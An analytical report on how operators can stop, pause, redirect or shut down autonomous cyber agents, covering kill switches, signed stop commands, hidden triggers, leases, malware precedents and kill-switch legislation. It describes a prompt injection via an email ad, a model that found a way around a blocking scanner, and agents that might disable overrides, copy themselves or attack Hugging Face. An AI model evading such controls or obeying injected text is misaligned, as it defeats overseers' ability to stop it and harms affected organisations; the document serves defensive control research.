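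A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all, so an interruption can't leave the group half-finished. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new format in 1,000 batches, each a single transaction. If it stops in the middle of batch 401, the database undoes that batch and 400,000 records remain in the new format. No record is damaged, but the company's software may not be able to work with a mixture of formats. The operator can avoid this problem by keeping the old copy in service until the whole migration has passed its checks. If the agent deletes old records as it goes, stopping it can leave the company without a complete copy in either format.

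In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) recommends transactions, idempotent actions and compensating actions. An idempotent action has the same effect whether it runs once or several times, so an operator who isn't sure whether batch 401 finished can safely run it again. A compensating action, such as refunding a payment, makes up for an action that can't be undone.

Work handed to other services is the hardest to stop because the operator may not control those services. An opinion article in Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. The article adds that operators may see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still working through earlier instructions.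 It cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models, as well as stop the agents' processes.

An operator can keep a register of every job an agent delegates, recording which service received it and how to cancel it. Jobs are safer if they check the agent's permission when they run rather than only when the agent submits them, because withdrawing the permission then stops them too, though neither measure can recall an email that has already been sent.

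These cases suggest a fuller test. A cyber agent is in a safe state when:

- it can start nothing new;
- nothing it has already started, including work at other services, will do serious harm;
- nobody can use the access it opened;
- the services that people depend on are working, with or without it.

Killing the process guarantees only the first, and even that fails if there are other copies or something restarts the agent.

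### A graded set of responses

Since no single response meets the test in every case, an operator needs several.

| Response | What it does | When it is the safe choice | When it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds new actions; keeps memory and connections | The alarm is doubtful and no change is half finished | Harmful jobs are running in the background, or people depend on the agent's next action |
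| Read-only | Lets the agent observe and report but change nothing | Someone still has to watch the network | The feared harm is theft of data |
| Quarantine | Cuts all connections except the operator's | The agent may be hijacked or spreading, and investigators need its memory | The agent is keeping an essential service running |
| Revoke credentials | Makes passwords and access keys useless | Copies or delegated jobs may be using them | Other services share them, or the clean-up needs them |
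| Terminate | Ends the process and prevents a restart | The operator no longer trusts the agent, and logs exist elsewhere | Its memory holds the only record of what it changed |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state | The changes are on the operator's systems and the record of them is reliable | Others have built on the changes, or the earlier state has the flaw that let an attacker in |

A stronger response can make things worse, and some responses work best together, so they don't form a simple escalation sequence. For a hijacked penetration tester, the operator might quarantine the agent, copy its memory, run the clean-up program with separate credentials, revoke the agent's credentials and only then terminate it. If the agent is actively destroying data, the operator should terminate it first, even though this may leave more to clean up.

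Commercial products already include several of these responses. MuleSoft, a software company, documents a procedure for staff to review a flagged agent and clear or quarantine it. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product that stops an agent, prevents it from restarting on chosen machines and bars it from the company network. Another firm, Straiker, offers to suspend an agent, revoke its access to tools and data, or take it offline. These descriptions come from the vendors, and they cover the agent more than the work it leaves behind.

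Safe states can also be more finely graded. *SafeMCP* (2026) proposes removing the tools that would lead to an unsafe result and letting the agent continue with the rest. Nowaczyk's design falls back to monitoring only, or to running equipment at reduced power, when checks fail or uncertainty is high.

How strongly to respond depends on how reliable the alarm is. If stopping an agent costs $S$, failing to stop a bad one costs $D$, and the alarm is true with probability $p$, stopping is worthwhile when

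$$pD > S, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{S}{D}$$

Suppose interrupting a migration costs $50,000 and letting a hijacked agent finish it would cost $1 million. The operator should interrupt when the alarm is more than 5 per cent likely to be true. In the earlier example of monitoring in stages, 0.1 per cent of alarms were true after the first stage and 8 per cent after the second, so the operator should wait for the second stage before interrupting. A one-minute pause that costs $500 has a threshold of only 0.05 per cent, so a first-stage alarm justifies it, provided the pause holds off the harm. In practice, $D$ is hard to estimate for a system that has never failed.

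The response an operator chooses shouldn't create new dangers. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of agents that respond to sound, offers a rule that also applies to cyber agents: a fallback may reduce what a system can do, but it should not expand its authority, skip confirmations or act on outdated information. A clean-up program with unlimited administrator rights would break this rule. So would an agent that resumes its old plan after a six-hour pause without checking whether the network has changed.

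An agent on an opponent's machine has fewer good options. Pausing it leaves its weights and memory where the opponent can copy them. Terminating the agent and deleting them will more often be the safest response, although this removes the evidence and leaves any changes it made to the machine in place.

### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

Many alarms concern a single bad action within a legitimate task. The harness can refuse that action, explain why and let the agent try something else. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compared this with stopping the agent. The paper's system tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against fixed rules. In one test, a user asked an agent to buy a shirt again, and an advertisement in an email that the agent read included an instruction to buy diet pills as well. The system can block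 the diet pill purchase because the product came from an email instead of the user's order history.

The researchers tested the same rules with three responses to a violation, using the open model Qwen3 235B on tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Attacks succeeded close to 0 per cent of the time with all three, but the effect on legitimate work varied widely.

| Response to a violation | Change in task success, in percentage points |
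|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 |
| Let the agent retry, with a generic warning | −10.5 |
| Let the agent retry, with the broken rule and suitable data sources | +6.5 |

The rules therefore provided the protection, while the response mainly determined how much useful work agents still completed. Specific feedback did better than no defence because it returned agents to their task after an attack had diverted them. This is good evidence for redirection in office work, but weaker evidence for cyber operations, because the test used one standard type of attack and rules about single actions. A language model also wrote the rules for each task from examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. The team received money or computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, several of which sell AI services.

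Security firms, some of which sell redirection tools, also favour this approach. The Finnish technology site ETN reports experiments by the security company Check Point in which offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, while agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without safeguards. Check Point has a commercial interest in the result, and the report gives no figures. Still, the company reasonably distinguishes hijacked agents, which the operator should stop immediately and automatically, from the much more common agents that pursue their assigned task too hard. It also warns that users will look for ways around safeguards that interrupt work too readily.

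In Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026), Airlock Digital, another vendor, claims that merely blocking an action can make an agent's behaviour riskier, because the agent looks for another route to its goal. The company offers no data, but its claim fits what OpenAI saw when a scanner blocked its long-running model and the model found a way around the scanner. The same episode also shows that explaining a refusal can be dangerous, because an explanation that helps a compliant agent find a permitted route can also help a non-compliant one find a gap in the rules.

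Even honest agents may respond badly to an intervention. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a coding agent with guardrails learned from earlier failures, and in 55 of 300 runs the agent left harmless work undone after a guardrail intervened. The study calls continuing safely after an intervention the main remaining challenge. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots and similar systems, notes that replanning takes extra time and may still produce an unsafe plan after repeated attempts.

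The number of attempts therefore needs a limit. If a hijacked agent keeps proposing harmful actions and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one gets through is 14 per cent after three attempts and 40 per cent after ten. *OSGuard* (2026) ends the task if the agent proposes nothing acceptable within its allowed attempts. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently blocks the tool call and sends a person the full history, including all the feedback the agent received. For a cyber agent with work in progress, blocking the call and alerting a person is safer than ending the task only if the person steps in before the unfinished work does harm.

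## Kill switches operated from outside

A harness can refuse harmful actions one at a time only while it is working properly and somebody answers its alerts. Otherwise, a person or program outside the agent has to stop it with a kill switch. A kill switch can cut off any of several things the agent depends on, from its own process to the building's electricity, and different people control them.

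### What a kill switch can cut

| What the switch cuts | Who controls it | What it reaches | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process | The machine's administrator | One running copy | Other copies; programs the agent has launched |
| Credentials | Whoever issues the accounts and keys | Every copy that uses them | Work that needs no login |
| Network access | The network's administrator, a cloud company or an internet provider | Every machine behind the block | Harm inside the blocked-off area |
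| The model service | The model's developer or the company that hosts it | Every agent on the account, wherever it runs | Agents with their own copy of the weights |
| Power | Whoever runs the building | Everything on that supply | Copies in other buildings |

An operator can stop an agent quickly by ending its process, but the agent may be running again within seconds. Many servers run supervising software that restarts any program that stops, usually to keep a website available. The operator has to switch off the restart as well.

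An agent can keep its access for a while after its credentials are revoked. Many services issue tokens, signed passes that other systems accept until they expire without checking with the issuer again. If tokens last an hour and the operator closes the agent's account at a random moment, the current token stays valid for another half an hour on average. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 360 actions in that time. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to 30 actions. The agent also needs its own account, because revoking one borrowed from an engineer locks out someone who may be trying to repair the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) included both short-lived credentials and separate identities in recommendations published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

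Network blocks have a similar limitation. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so a connection the agent has already opened stays up until somebody closes it. The agent can also still act on machines on its own side of the block. If an agent is deleting files on a hospital's internal servers, disconnecting the hospital from the internet won't stop it unless the agent's model runs outside the hospital.

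Many agents rely on a model that runs on another company's servers. When the supplier closes an account, every agent using that account stops choosing actions, wherever its harness is running. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over about ten days. Closing an account doesn't stop an agent that has its own copy of the model weights or can switch suppliers. It also doesn't stop scripts that an agent has already started, because they don't need the model.

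Cutting the power is the hardest shutdown method for an agent to prevent, because the switch can be physical, with no network connection. The researchers who proposed kill switches for autonomous cyber agents in March 2026 favour physical shutdown because a capable agent might sabotage a digital one. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through power cuts, so staff need an emergency switch that disconnects those too. Using it would also shut down the machines of every other customer on the same supply and erase the agent's working memory, which investigators may need.

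The NCSC's interim August advice covers the process, network and model cuts. The agency asks organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, or "pull the plug", as quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It also asks operators to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace back to them. This helps in an emergency because the first person to notice the damage may be an outsider who needs to know whom to call. The agency is still working on formal guidance.

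Some makers of security products claim to automate some of this. CrowdStrike, for example, claims that its 2026 product can cut off an agent at the process and the company network. With any product, the reliability of a cut depends on how independent it is of the agent. An agent that manages a company's cloud account may have permission to restart its own process, issue itself new credentials and reopen the firewall. The operator therefore needs at least one cut that the agent's credentials cannot reverse, such as the model supplier's controls or a physical switch.

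### Authenticating a stop command

A stop command that travels over a network needs authentication, or anyone who learns its format can stop the agent. The operator can sign it, as a developer signs a model's weights, and the harness can check the signature. The harness should do this rather than the model, because a model may misread a command or fail to follow it. The harness accepts a command $m$ with signature $s$ only if

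$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{pub}}, m, s) = 1, \quad \text{id}(m) = \text{id}_{\text{agent}}, \quad n(m) > n_{\text{last}}$$

Here $k_{\text{pub}}$ is the operator's public key, $\text{id}(m)$ is the agent named in the command, $n(m)$ is the command's serial number, and $n_{\text{last}}$ is the highest serial number the harness has accepted. Naming the agent prevents an opponent from using a command meant for one agent on another. The serial number prevents replay, in which an opponent records a genuine stop command and sends it again after the operator has restarted the agent.

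Public-key signatures are especially useful when an opponent might capture an agent. If the operator and all its agents shared one secret password, an opponent who captured one agent could use the password to stop the rest. With public-key signatures, a captured harness holds only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

However, signatures do not ensure that a command arrives. An opponent who controls the machine can discard the message, and so can an agent that has taken control of its own harness. The opponent can also remove the code that checks for stop commands and keep the agent running for their own purposes.

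The operator also has to decide who holds the private key. In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to settle before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company, told Professional Security that somebody must be able to stop it immediately, "without a meeting". But if more people can act alone, thieves have more keys to steal. Suppose each holder has a 90 per cent chance of responding in time, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year.

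| Who must sign | Chance that the operator can stop the agent in time | Chance in a year that thieves can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of three holders | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three holders | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three holders | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Letting any of the three act alone is sensible for an agent that tests websites, because a false stop wastes only a few hours. Requiring two signatures suits an agent that could do harm by stopping suddenly, such as one defending a hospital. Requiring all three would leave the operator unable to act in more than a quarter of emergencies. The figures hold only if the risks are independent, so three keys in one office safe would be much less secure than the table indicates.

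### A hidden trigger for agents out of contact

An operator who doesn't know where a covert agent is can't send it a command. The March 2026 paper suggests building in a hidden trigger that only the deployer knows how to set off. It compares this to the XZ Utils attack, in which somebody planted dormant malicious code in a widely used open-source library, and only the holder of a particular cryptographic key could activate it. The attack also shows that others can discover a hidden trigger. An engineer found the code in 2024 after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower.

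The trigger could be in the agent's weights or in its harness. A trigger in the weights is a phrase that the model has learned to respond to, which is hard to find among billions of parameters. But a language model cannot reliably verify a signature unaided, so anyone who sees the phrase work once can use it against every other copy. A harness can verify signatures, which makes a trigger there much harder to forge. However, the harness must contain code that looks for the trigger, and a captor or the agent itself may find that code.

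The researchers say it is difficult for the operator to deliver the trigger without revealing who sent it, and to keep the agent from recognising or disabling the mechanism.

Delivery is difficult because the operator has to put the trigger where the agent will come across it. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reading the trigger on any given day. The expected number still running after $t$ days is

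$$N(t) = 1{,}000 \times 0.8^{t}$$

About 107 copies would be left after ten days and about one after 30. If the remaining copies could also reproduce, the total would not fall as long as they added more than one new copy a day for every four running. Delivering the stop message could also expose the operator, since investigators who see an agent stop after reading it will want to know who wrote it.

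To keep the agent from learning about the trigger, the researchers suggest removing any mention of it from the training data. This may work for the details of one particular trigger, but the general idea is already in published research. An agent that looks for weaknesses in software for a living might reasonably suspect that its own harness contains one. (The same goes for an opponent who captures it.)

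A hidden trigger also complicates integrity monitoring, because auditors who search the model for backdoors may find the deliberate one. They may report it as an attack or remove it if the operator hasn't told them about it beforehand, but telling them means more people know the secret.

### The conflict between override and tamper resistance

Both signed commands and hidden triggers run into a conflict that the March 2026 researchers describe. They want a last-resort human override in a system that also resists all tampering. The argument has five premises:

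1. An operator must be able to stop the agent even when the agent's own judgement is wrong, so the stop has to work without the agent's consent.
2. Opponents would like to stop the agent or take control of it, so it must not yield to anybody else.
3. The system can tell the operator from an opponent only by something the operator alone has, such as a key, a server or physical access.
4. An opponent can steal that thing, imitate it or prevent its use.
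5. A cyber agent is skilled at finding and defeating security mechanisms, and an override is one.

Any override is therefore a target for both the agent and its opponents, and no design can guarantee that the override will always work for the operator and never for anyone else. This argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that every override is equally dangerous.

A stolen kill-switch key is less dangerous if it can only stop the agent. The thief could disrupt an operation, but a key that also changes the agent's goals would let them use the agent as a weapon. Operators should therefore keep the power to stop the agent separate from the power to change its goals, even though a single control channel would be simpler to build.

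How tightly access to a kill switch should be restricted also depends on the agent's job. A company that hires a penetration-testing agent loses little if an employee stops it unnecessarily, so it can give many people access to the switch. An agent that guards a hospital needs a better-protected switch, because an intruder may try to turn the agent off first. For covert agents, the researchers would rather risk a false stop.

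The agent's skill is a serious problem only where the agent can reach the kill switch. It may be able to find a flaw in a harness on its own machine, but it has far less chance to interfere with a model supplier's billing system or a switch on a wall. Agents are therefore easier to stop safely when they depend on something the operator keeps under its own control, and hardest to stop safely when they carry everything they need to run.

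### WannaCry and Emotet

Two malware episodes show what happens when someone other than the author uses a program's stop mechanism. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment for their return, began spreading between computers without human help. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Before doing its damage on a new machine, it tried to contact an unregistered web domain with a long, meaningless name, and it stopped if it received an answer.

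Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the domain in WannaCry's code and registered it for about ten dollars. He wanted to count infections and learned only later that he had stopped most of the outbreak. The switch required no key, so anyone could have triggered it by registering the domain. This flaw was fortunate in WannaCry, but in a hospital's defensive agent it would let an outsider shut the agent down.

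WannaCry's check was also not fail-safe, because the program kept running if a machine couldn't reach the domain. Companies whose networks blocked the address therefore lost the switch's protection. Attackers later tried to knock the domain offline with floods of traffic, which would have allowed the outbreak to resume. The switch did nothing for files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and new versions with a different domain or no check appeared within days.

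Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, authorities from eight countries took control of the servers that ran the network. Infected machines regularly contacted these servers for updates, so the police used the servers to send one. The update connected the machines to servers under police control and removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, but the delay gave investigators and victims time to look for it.

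The police succeeded because infected machines accepted commands from whoever controlled the servers. An intruder who takes over a legitimate agent's control servers may likewise be able to stop or redirect the agent. Keeping the signing key on a separate device would prevent this, but if criminals did the same, police could no longer issue commands by seizing their servers.

Emotet's removal also depended on infected machines contacting their command servers, which an agent that avoids contact with its operator would not do. Criminals later rebuilt the network, and Emotet was active again by November 2021.

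### Action against copies beyond the operator's reach

Once copies of an agent are running on machines that the operator can't command, other organisations have to stop them. A simpler form of this problem already exists with open-source attack frameworks, which no developer can switch off everywhere because each user runs a separate copy. The security company Infrawatch found such frameworks running on 8,105 internet hosts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Criminals often combine them with open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

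Cloud companies are best placed to act because they can suspend accounts, slow down the specialised chips that run a model, or disconnect a whole cluster. But they first have to know which customer is running the agent. The March 2026 researchers note that even large providers mainly check whether a customer can pay, and recommend stricter identity checks. Acting early also helps, because an agent that has spread across several companies and countries is much harder to remove than one in a single data centre.

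Internet providers can block the agent's traffic. One method, "blackholing", discards all traffic to a given address, which cuts off a control server without anyone having to seize it. Blocking works less well if the agent changes addresses or uses Tor, a volunteer network that hides where traffic comes from and where it goes. However, the March 2026 researchers cite an estimate that someone who spent about $80,000 a month running parts of Tor would have a 90 per cent chance of locating a particular hidden server within a month. A government could afford that to find one server, but a victim facing hundreds could not.

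Police can remove software from innocent people's machines if they have legal authority. The US Justice Department has used a search warrant to remove malware from hundreds of computers in the United States. Machines in other countries require the help of their governments, and an agent can move much faster than a request for legal assistance. Even an operation that cleaned 95 per cent of 8,105 hosts would leave about 400 infected. That would be a great success against tools that people direct, but an agent that copies itself could start again from the remaining hosts, perhaps after only a brief setback.

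*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Michael Vermeer of RAND, examines what governments could do if everything else failed. The options include shutting down large parts of the internet, damaging electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. To shut down the internet, governments could press the largest network companies to stop announcing the routes that tell traffic where to go. But many companies in many countries would have to cooperate quickly, and hospitals, banks and the people fighting the agent also depend on the internet. A nuclear explosion would do far more indiscriminate damage, and the second AI would need safeguards of its own, so none of these options is a substitute for stopping an agent while its operator still can.

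### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

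Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering them to others. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order would cost its owner far more than shutting it down. But the daily fine would be less than the daily revenue of a system earning more than $7.3 billion a year.

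The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. He also becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus that month, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down a dangerous model. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a news report on Lieu's website, quotes Moran as supporting continued progress in AI but wanting people to keep the ability to control what they build. The case for requiring a shutdown capability in advance is strong, because a company that discovers in an emergency that it can't shut down its own system has little time to fix the problem.

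Critics doubt that the government could use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the bill was very unlikely to let officials stop a cyber intrusion immediately. He thinks misuse or unforeseen problems are more likely, and fears a "false baseline of safety" in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better.

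The 15-day reporting deadline supports Thierer's point about speed. An agent that acts every five seconds can take about 259,000 actions in that time, so a federal order might come long after the harm. But the company could use its own switch without waiting for an order, so requiring companies to have a switch is more valuable than letting the government order its use. Thierer's worry about misuse applies mainly to the government's power to give that order.

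Reason also calls the bill a hasty reaction to a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's introduction two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack fits this description, but the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

The bill also might not have covered the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, but the attack began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Many of the most capable agents will still be unreleased and in internal testing when they first go wrong, so the exemption leaves out an important part of the risk.

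A shutdown order could also harm a system's users. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of business continuity. If a hospital's defensive agent relied on a model that the government shut down, the hospital would lose that protection, perhaps during the attack that prompted the order. A slowdown that exempted essential services would do less damage, but officials and the company would need to agree on the exemptions beforehand.

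### European rules and military exemptions

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has been less specific. He said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was likely to include AI protections focused on reporting and disclosing incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, said he hoped the government would also consider kill switches.

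The European Union's AI Act contains a more direct requirement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A button that only killed a cyber agent's process would often not meet the safe-state requirement. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

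Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, so whether it covers a cyber agent depends on what the agent does. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas or electricity. But according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. An agent that controls part of a power grid could therefore need a stop button, while one that only protects the grid's network might not. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

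The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must end the attack or seek further instructions. These requirements would be useful for a military cyber agent, but the directive explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities.

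A government's covert cyber agent thus falls outside the directive and the AI Act. It would also fall outside the Kill Switch Act unless the government offered it to others and earned hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Other rules may still apply, such as the US requirement that the president approve covert action. The March 2026 researchers recommend that a president or minister authorise high-risk operations only after a documented assessment of the agent's safeguards. For agents sent to destroy physical systems, they suggest constant human supervision with an immediate override, which would rule out sending such an agent where its operator could not communicate with it.

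## Expiry dates, heartbeats and self-termination

An operator who expects to lose touch with an agent can set it up beforehand to stop without a command. Dubber and Lazar point out that an armed robot that escapes human control can do only so much damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition or needs maintenance. Software has no such limit, so its designers have to add one. They can give an agent a fixed expiry date, a lease that lapses unless the operator renews it, or restrictions on where it may act and spread. They can also let the onboard monitor destroy the agent if it detects signs of tampering.

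### What became of Stuxnet's limits

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm had to work largely without its operators, as a disconnected agent would. Its developers programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, and a copy on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. The destructive code ran only if the surrounding equipment matched the plant's.

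Stuxnet's check on equipment worked. *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (Bellovin, Landau and Lin, 2017) notes that the worm reached computers in Iran, Indonesia, India and the United States but destroyed equipment only in Natanz.

Stuxnet's other limits did not contain it. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, two years before its end date, and by that September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. A limit of three computers per drive slows a worm but does not cap the total, because each newly infected computer can infect another drive. If each computer infected one drive, and each drive infected three more computers, the number of new infections would triple every round and reach $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ in the tenth.

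A cap on generations of copies would be a firmer limit. If the original may make three copies, each copy may make three more, and copying stops after the third generation, there can never be more than $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ agents. An expiry date limits how long an agent runs but not how widely it spreads, so it needs a cap like this as well. An agent that doubled in number every day would have more than 16,000 copies after two weeks.

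An expiry date also does little to restrain the operator. An earlier version of Stuxnet stopped spreading on 4 July 2009, but its developers had started releasing the replacement in June. Expiry dates are most useful when the job has a fixed end. A penetration tester with a one-week contract can set the agent to expire when the contract does, so nobody has to remember to switch it off.

### Limits on targets

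Bellovin, Landau and Lin set two conditions for a state to use a cyber weapon discriminately. The attacker must be able to direct it at chosen targets, and it must do little harm to anything else. A harness can partly meet the first condition by checking each command against a list of permitted addresses. The second is harder to meet because computers depend on each other in ways that outsiders cannot see, and a monitor cannot watch for damage to a connection that nobody knows about. In one of their examples, an attack on a foreign ministry's mail server also cuts off the health ministry, which uses the same server.

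They also consider marking protected systems, as a red cross marks a hospital. Governments could publish the addresses of hospital computers or store a standard file on them, and agents could be built to avoid those computers. But an army could put the same file on its own computers, and an agent might reveal itself by looking for the file. Published addresses would also go out of date.

The right limits depend on what the agent is for. In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) complained that a draft of Bellovin's paper was confusing because it used "cyber weapons" for both spying and attack. The published version distinguishes the two by what the program does once it arrives. For a spying agent, the most important limits are on how far it spreads and what it may copy. An agent that can destroy things also needs limits on individual commands.

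Defenders can set much tighter limits because they own the network. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes a NATO research group's design for agents that protect military vehicles and other equipment. Such an agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer it resides on. It may copy itself only from one friendly computer to another, and only under exceptional conditions specified in advance. These limits contain damage but don't prevent it, and the group accepts that an agent might break the computer it is defending.

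### Choosing the length of a lease

A lease lets an agent run only until a set expiry time unless the operator renews it. The operator regularly sends a signed renewal, or heartbeat, that names the agent and gives a new expiry time. The harness stops the agent when the latest valid expiry time passes. An opponent who blocks the renewals therefore stops the agent, whereas blocking a kill switch's stop command would keep it running.

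Ordinary communication failures also block renewals, so a short lease causes false trips. Suppose an agent loses contact once a week, for six hours on average, and the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution. If the operator renews the lease continuously while contact lasts, the chance that an outage outlasts a lease of $T$ hours is $e^{-T/6}$. With 52 outages a year, the expected number of false trips a year is

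$$52 \times e^{-T/6}$$

| Lease | Chance that an outage outlasts it | False trips | Actions possible after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 13.5% | 7 a year | 8,640 |
| 24 hours | 1.8% | About 1 a year | 17,280 |
| 48 hours | 0.03% | 1 in 57 years | 34,560 |
| 72 hours | 0.0006% | 1 in about 3,100 years | 51,840 |

The last column assumes one action every five seconds. Extending the limit from 24 to 48 hours eliminates almost all false trips but doubles the time an agent can run without supervision. Extending it to 72 hours adds another day of risk and prevents almost no additional false trips.

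Renewing the lease more often also reduces the number of times an outage stops the agent. If the operator renewed a 24-hour lease once a day, just as it ran out, any outage at that moment would stop the agent. Contact is down about 3.6 per cent of the time, so this would happen about 13 times a year. With hourly renewals, it would happen about once a year.

The best length balances the two costs. Let $\lambda$ be the number of outages a year, $\mu$ their average length in hours and $C$ the cost of a false trip. Let $\nu$ be the number of times a year that the operator needs the lease to stop a runaway agent, and $h$ the damage such an agent does per hour. The yearly cost is $\lambda C e^{-T/\mu} + \nu h T$, which is lowest when

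$$T = \mu \ln \frac{\lambda C}{\nu h \mu}$$

If a false trip costs $10,000, and a runaway agent appears once in ten years and does $10,000 of damage an hour, the best lease is about 27 hours. If the damage is $100,000 an hour, the best lease falls to 13 hours. The lease shortens slowly as the damage rises because of the logarithm, so a rough estimate of the damage is good enough.

The exponential distribution is a more serious weakness because it makes very long outages extremely rare. Suppose one outage in 50 has a different cause, such as a severed cable, and lasts ten days on average. A 48-hour lease would then lapse about once every 14 months instead of once in 57 years. Operators should therefore look at their longest past outages as well as the average before choosing a lease length.

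Leases work poorly for covert agents because every renewal is a message that somebody might notice. A fixed expiry date requires no contact, but the operator cannot shorten it if something goes wrong.

### Agents that have to act when contact is lost

Jamming is deliberate, unlike a random outage. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, expects sophisticated malware to begin by disrupting or faking a system's communications with its remote monitoring centre. If the defending agent had a 24-hour lease, the attacker would only have to block the line for a day for the lease to expire.

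Kott's design therefore does the opposite of a lease, because the agent has to act alone when it cannot communicate with the remote centre. The centre supervises it the rest of the time. Kott wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth so that the centre and the agent do not interfere with each other.

An operator can reconcile these approaches by leasing the agent's powers individually. When contact is lost, a hospital's defence agent could keep the power to detect intruders and quarantine files on its own machine but lose the power to disconnect other machines or copy itself. An attacker who jammed the line would then weaken the defence without removing it. The powers that remain still need limits that don't depend on contact, such as the NATO group's rule about staying on one computer.

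### When an agent should destroy itself

A lease cannot help if an agent is compromised an hour after the lease is renewed. The onboard monitor's self-destruct sequence covers such cases. The March 2026 researchers want the monitor to err towards termination because they expect a captured or runaway agent to do far more harm than a failed operation.

A short calculation shows how far the advice goes. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is compromised, $L$ the loss if a compromised agent runs on, and $C$ the cost of destroying a healthy one. Letting the agent run has an expected cost of $pL$, and stopping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Stopping is better when

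$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

The earlier rule for responding to alarms, $p > S/D$, counted the harm from interrupting the agent whether or not the alarm was true. Here that harm counts only if the agent is healthy, because a compromised agent is no longer doing useful work. The two rules give almost the same answer when the possible loss from a compromise is large.

| Loss compared with the cost of a false trip | Stop when the probability of compromise exceeds |
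|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
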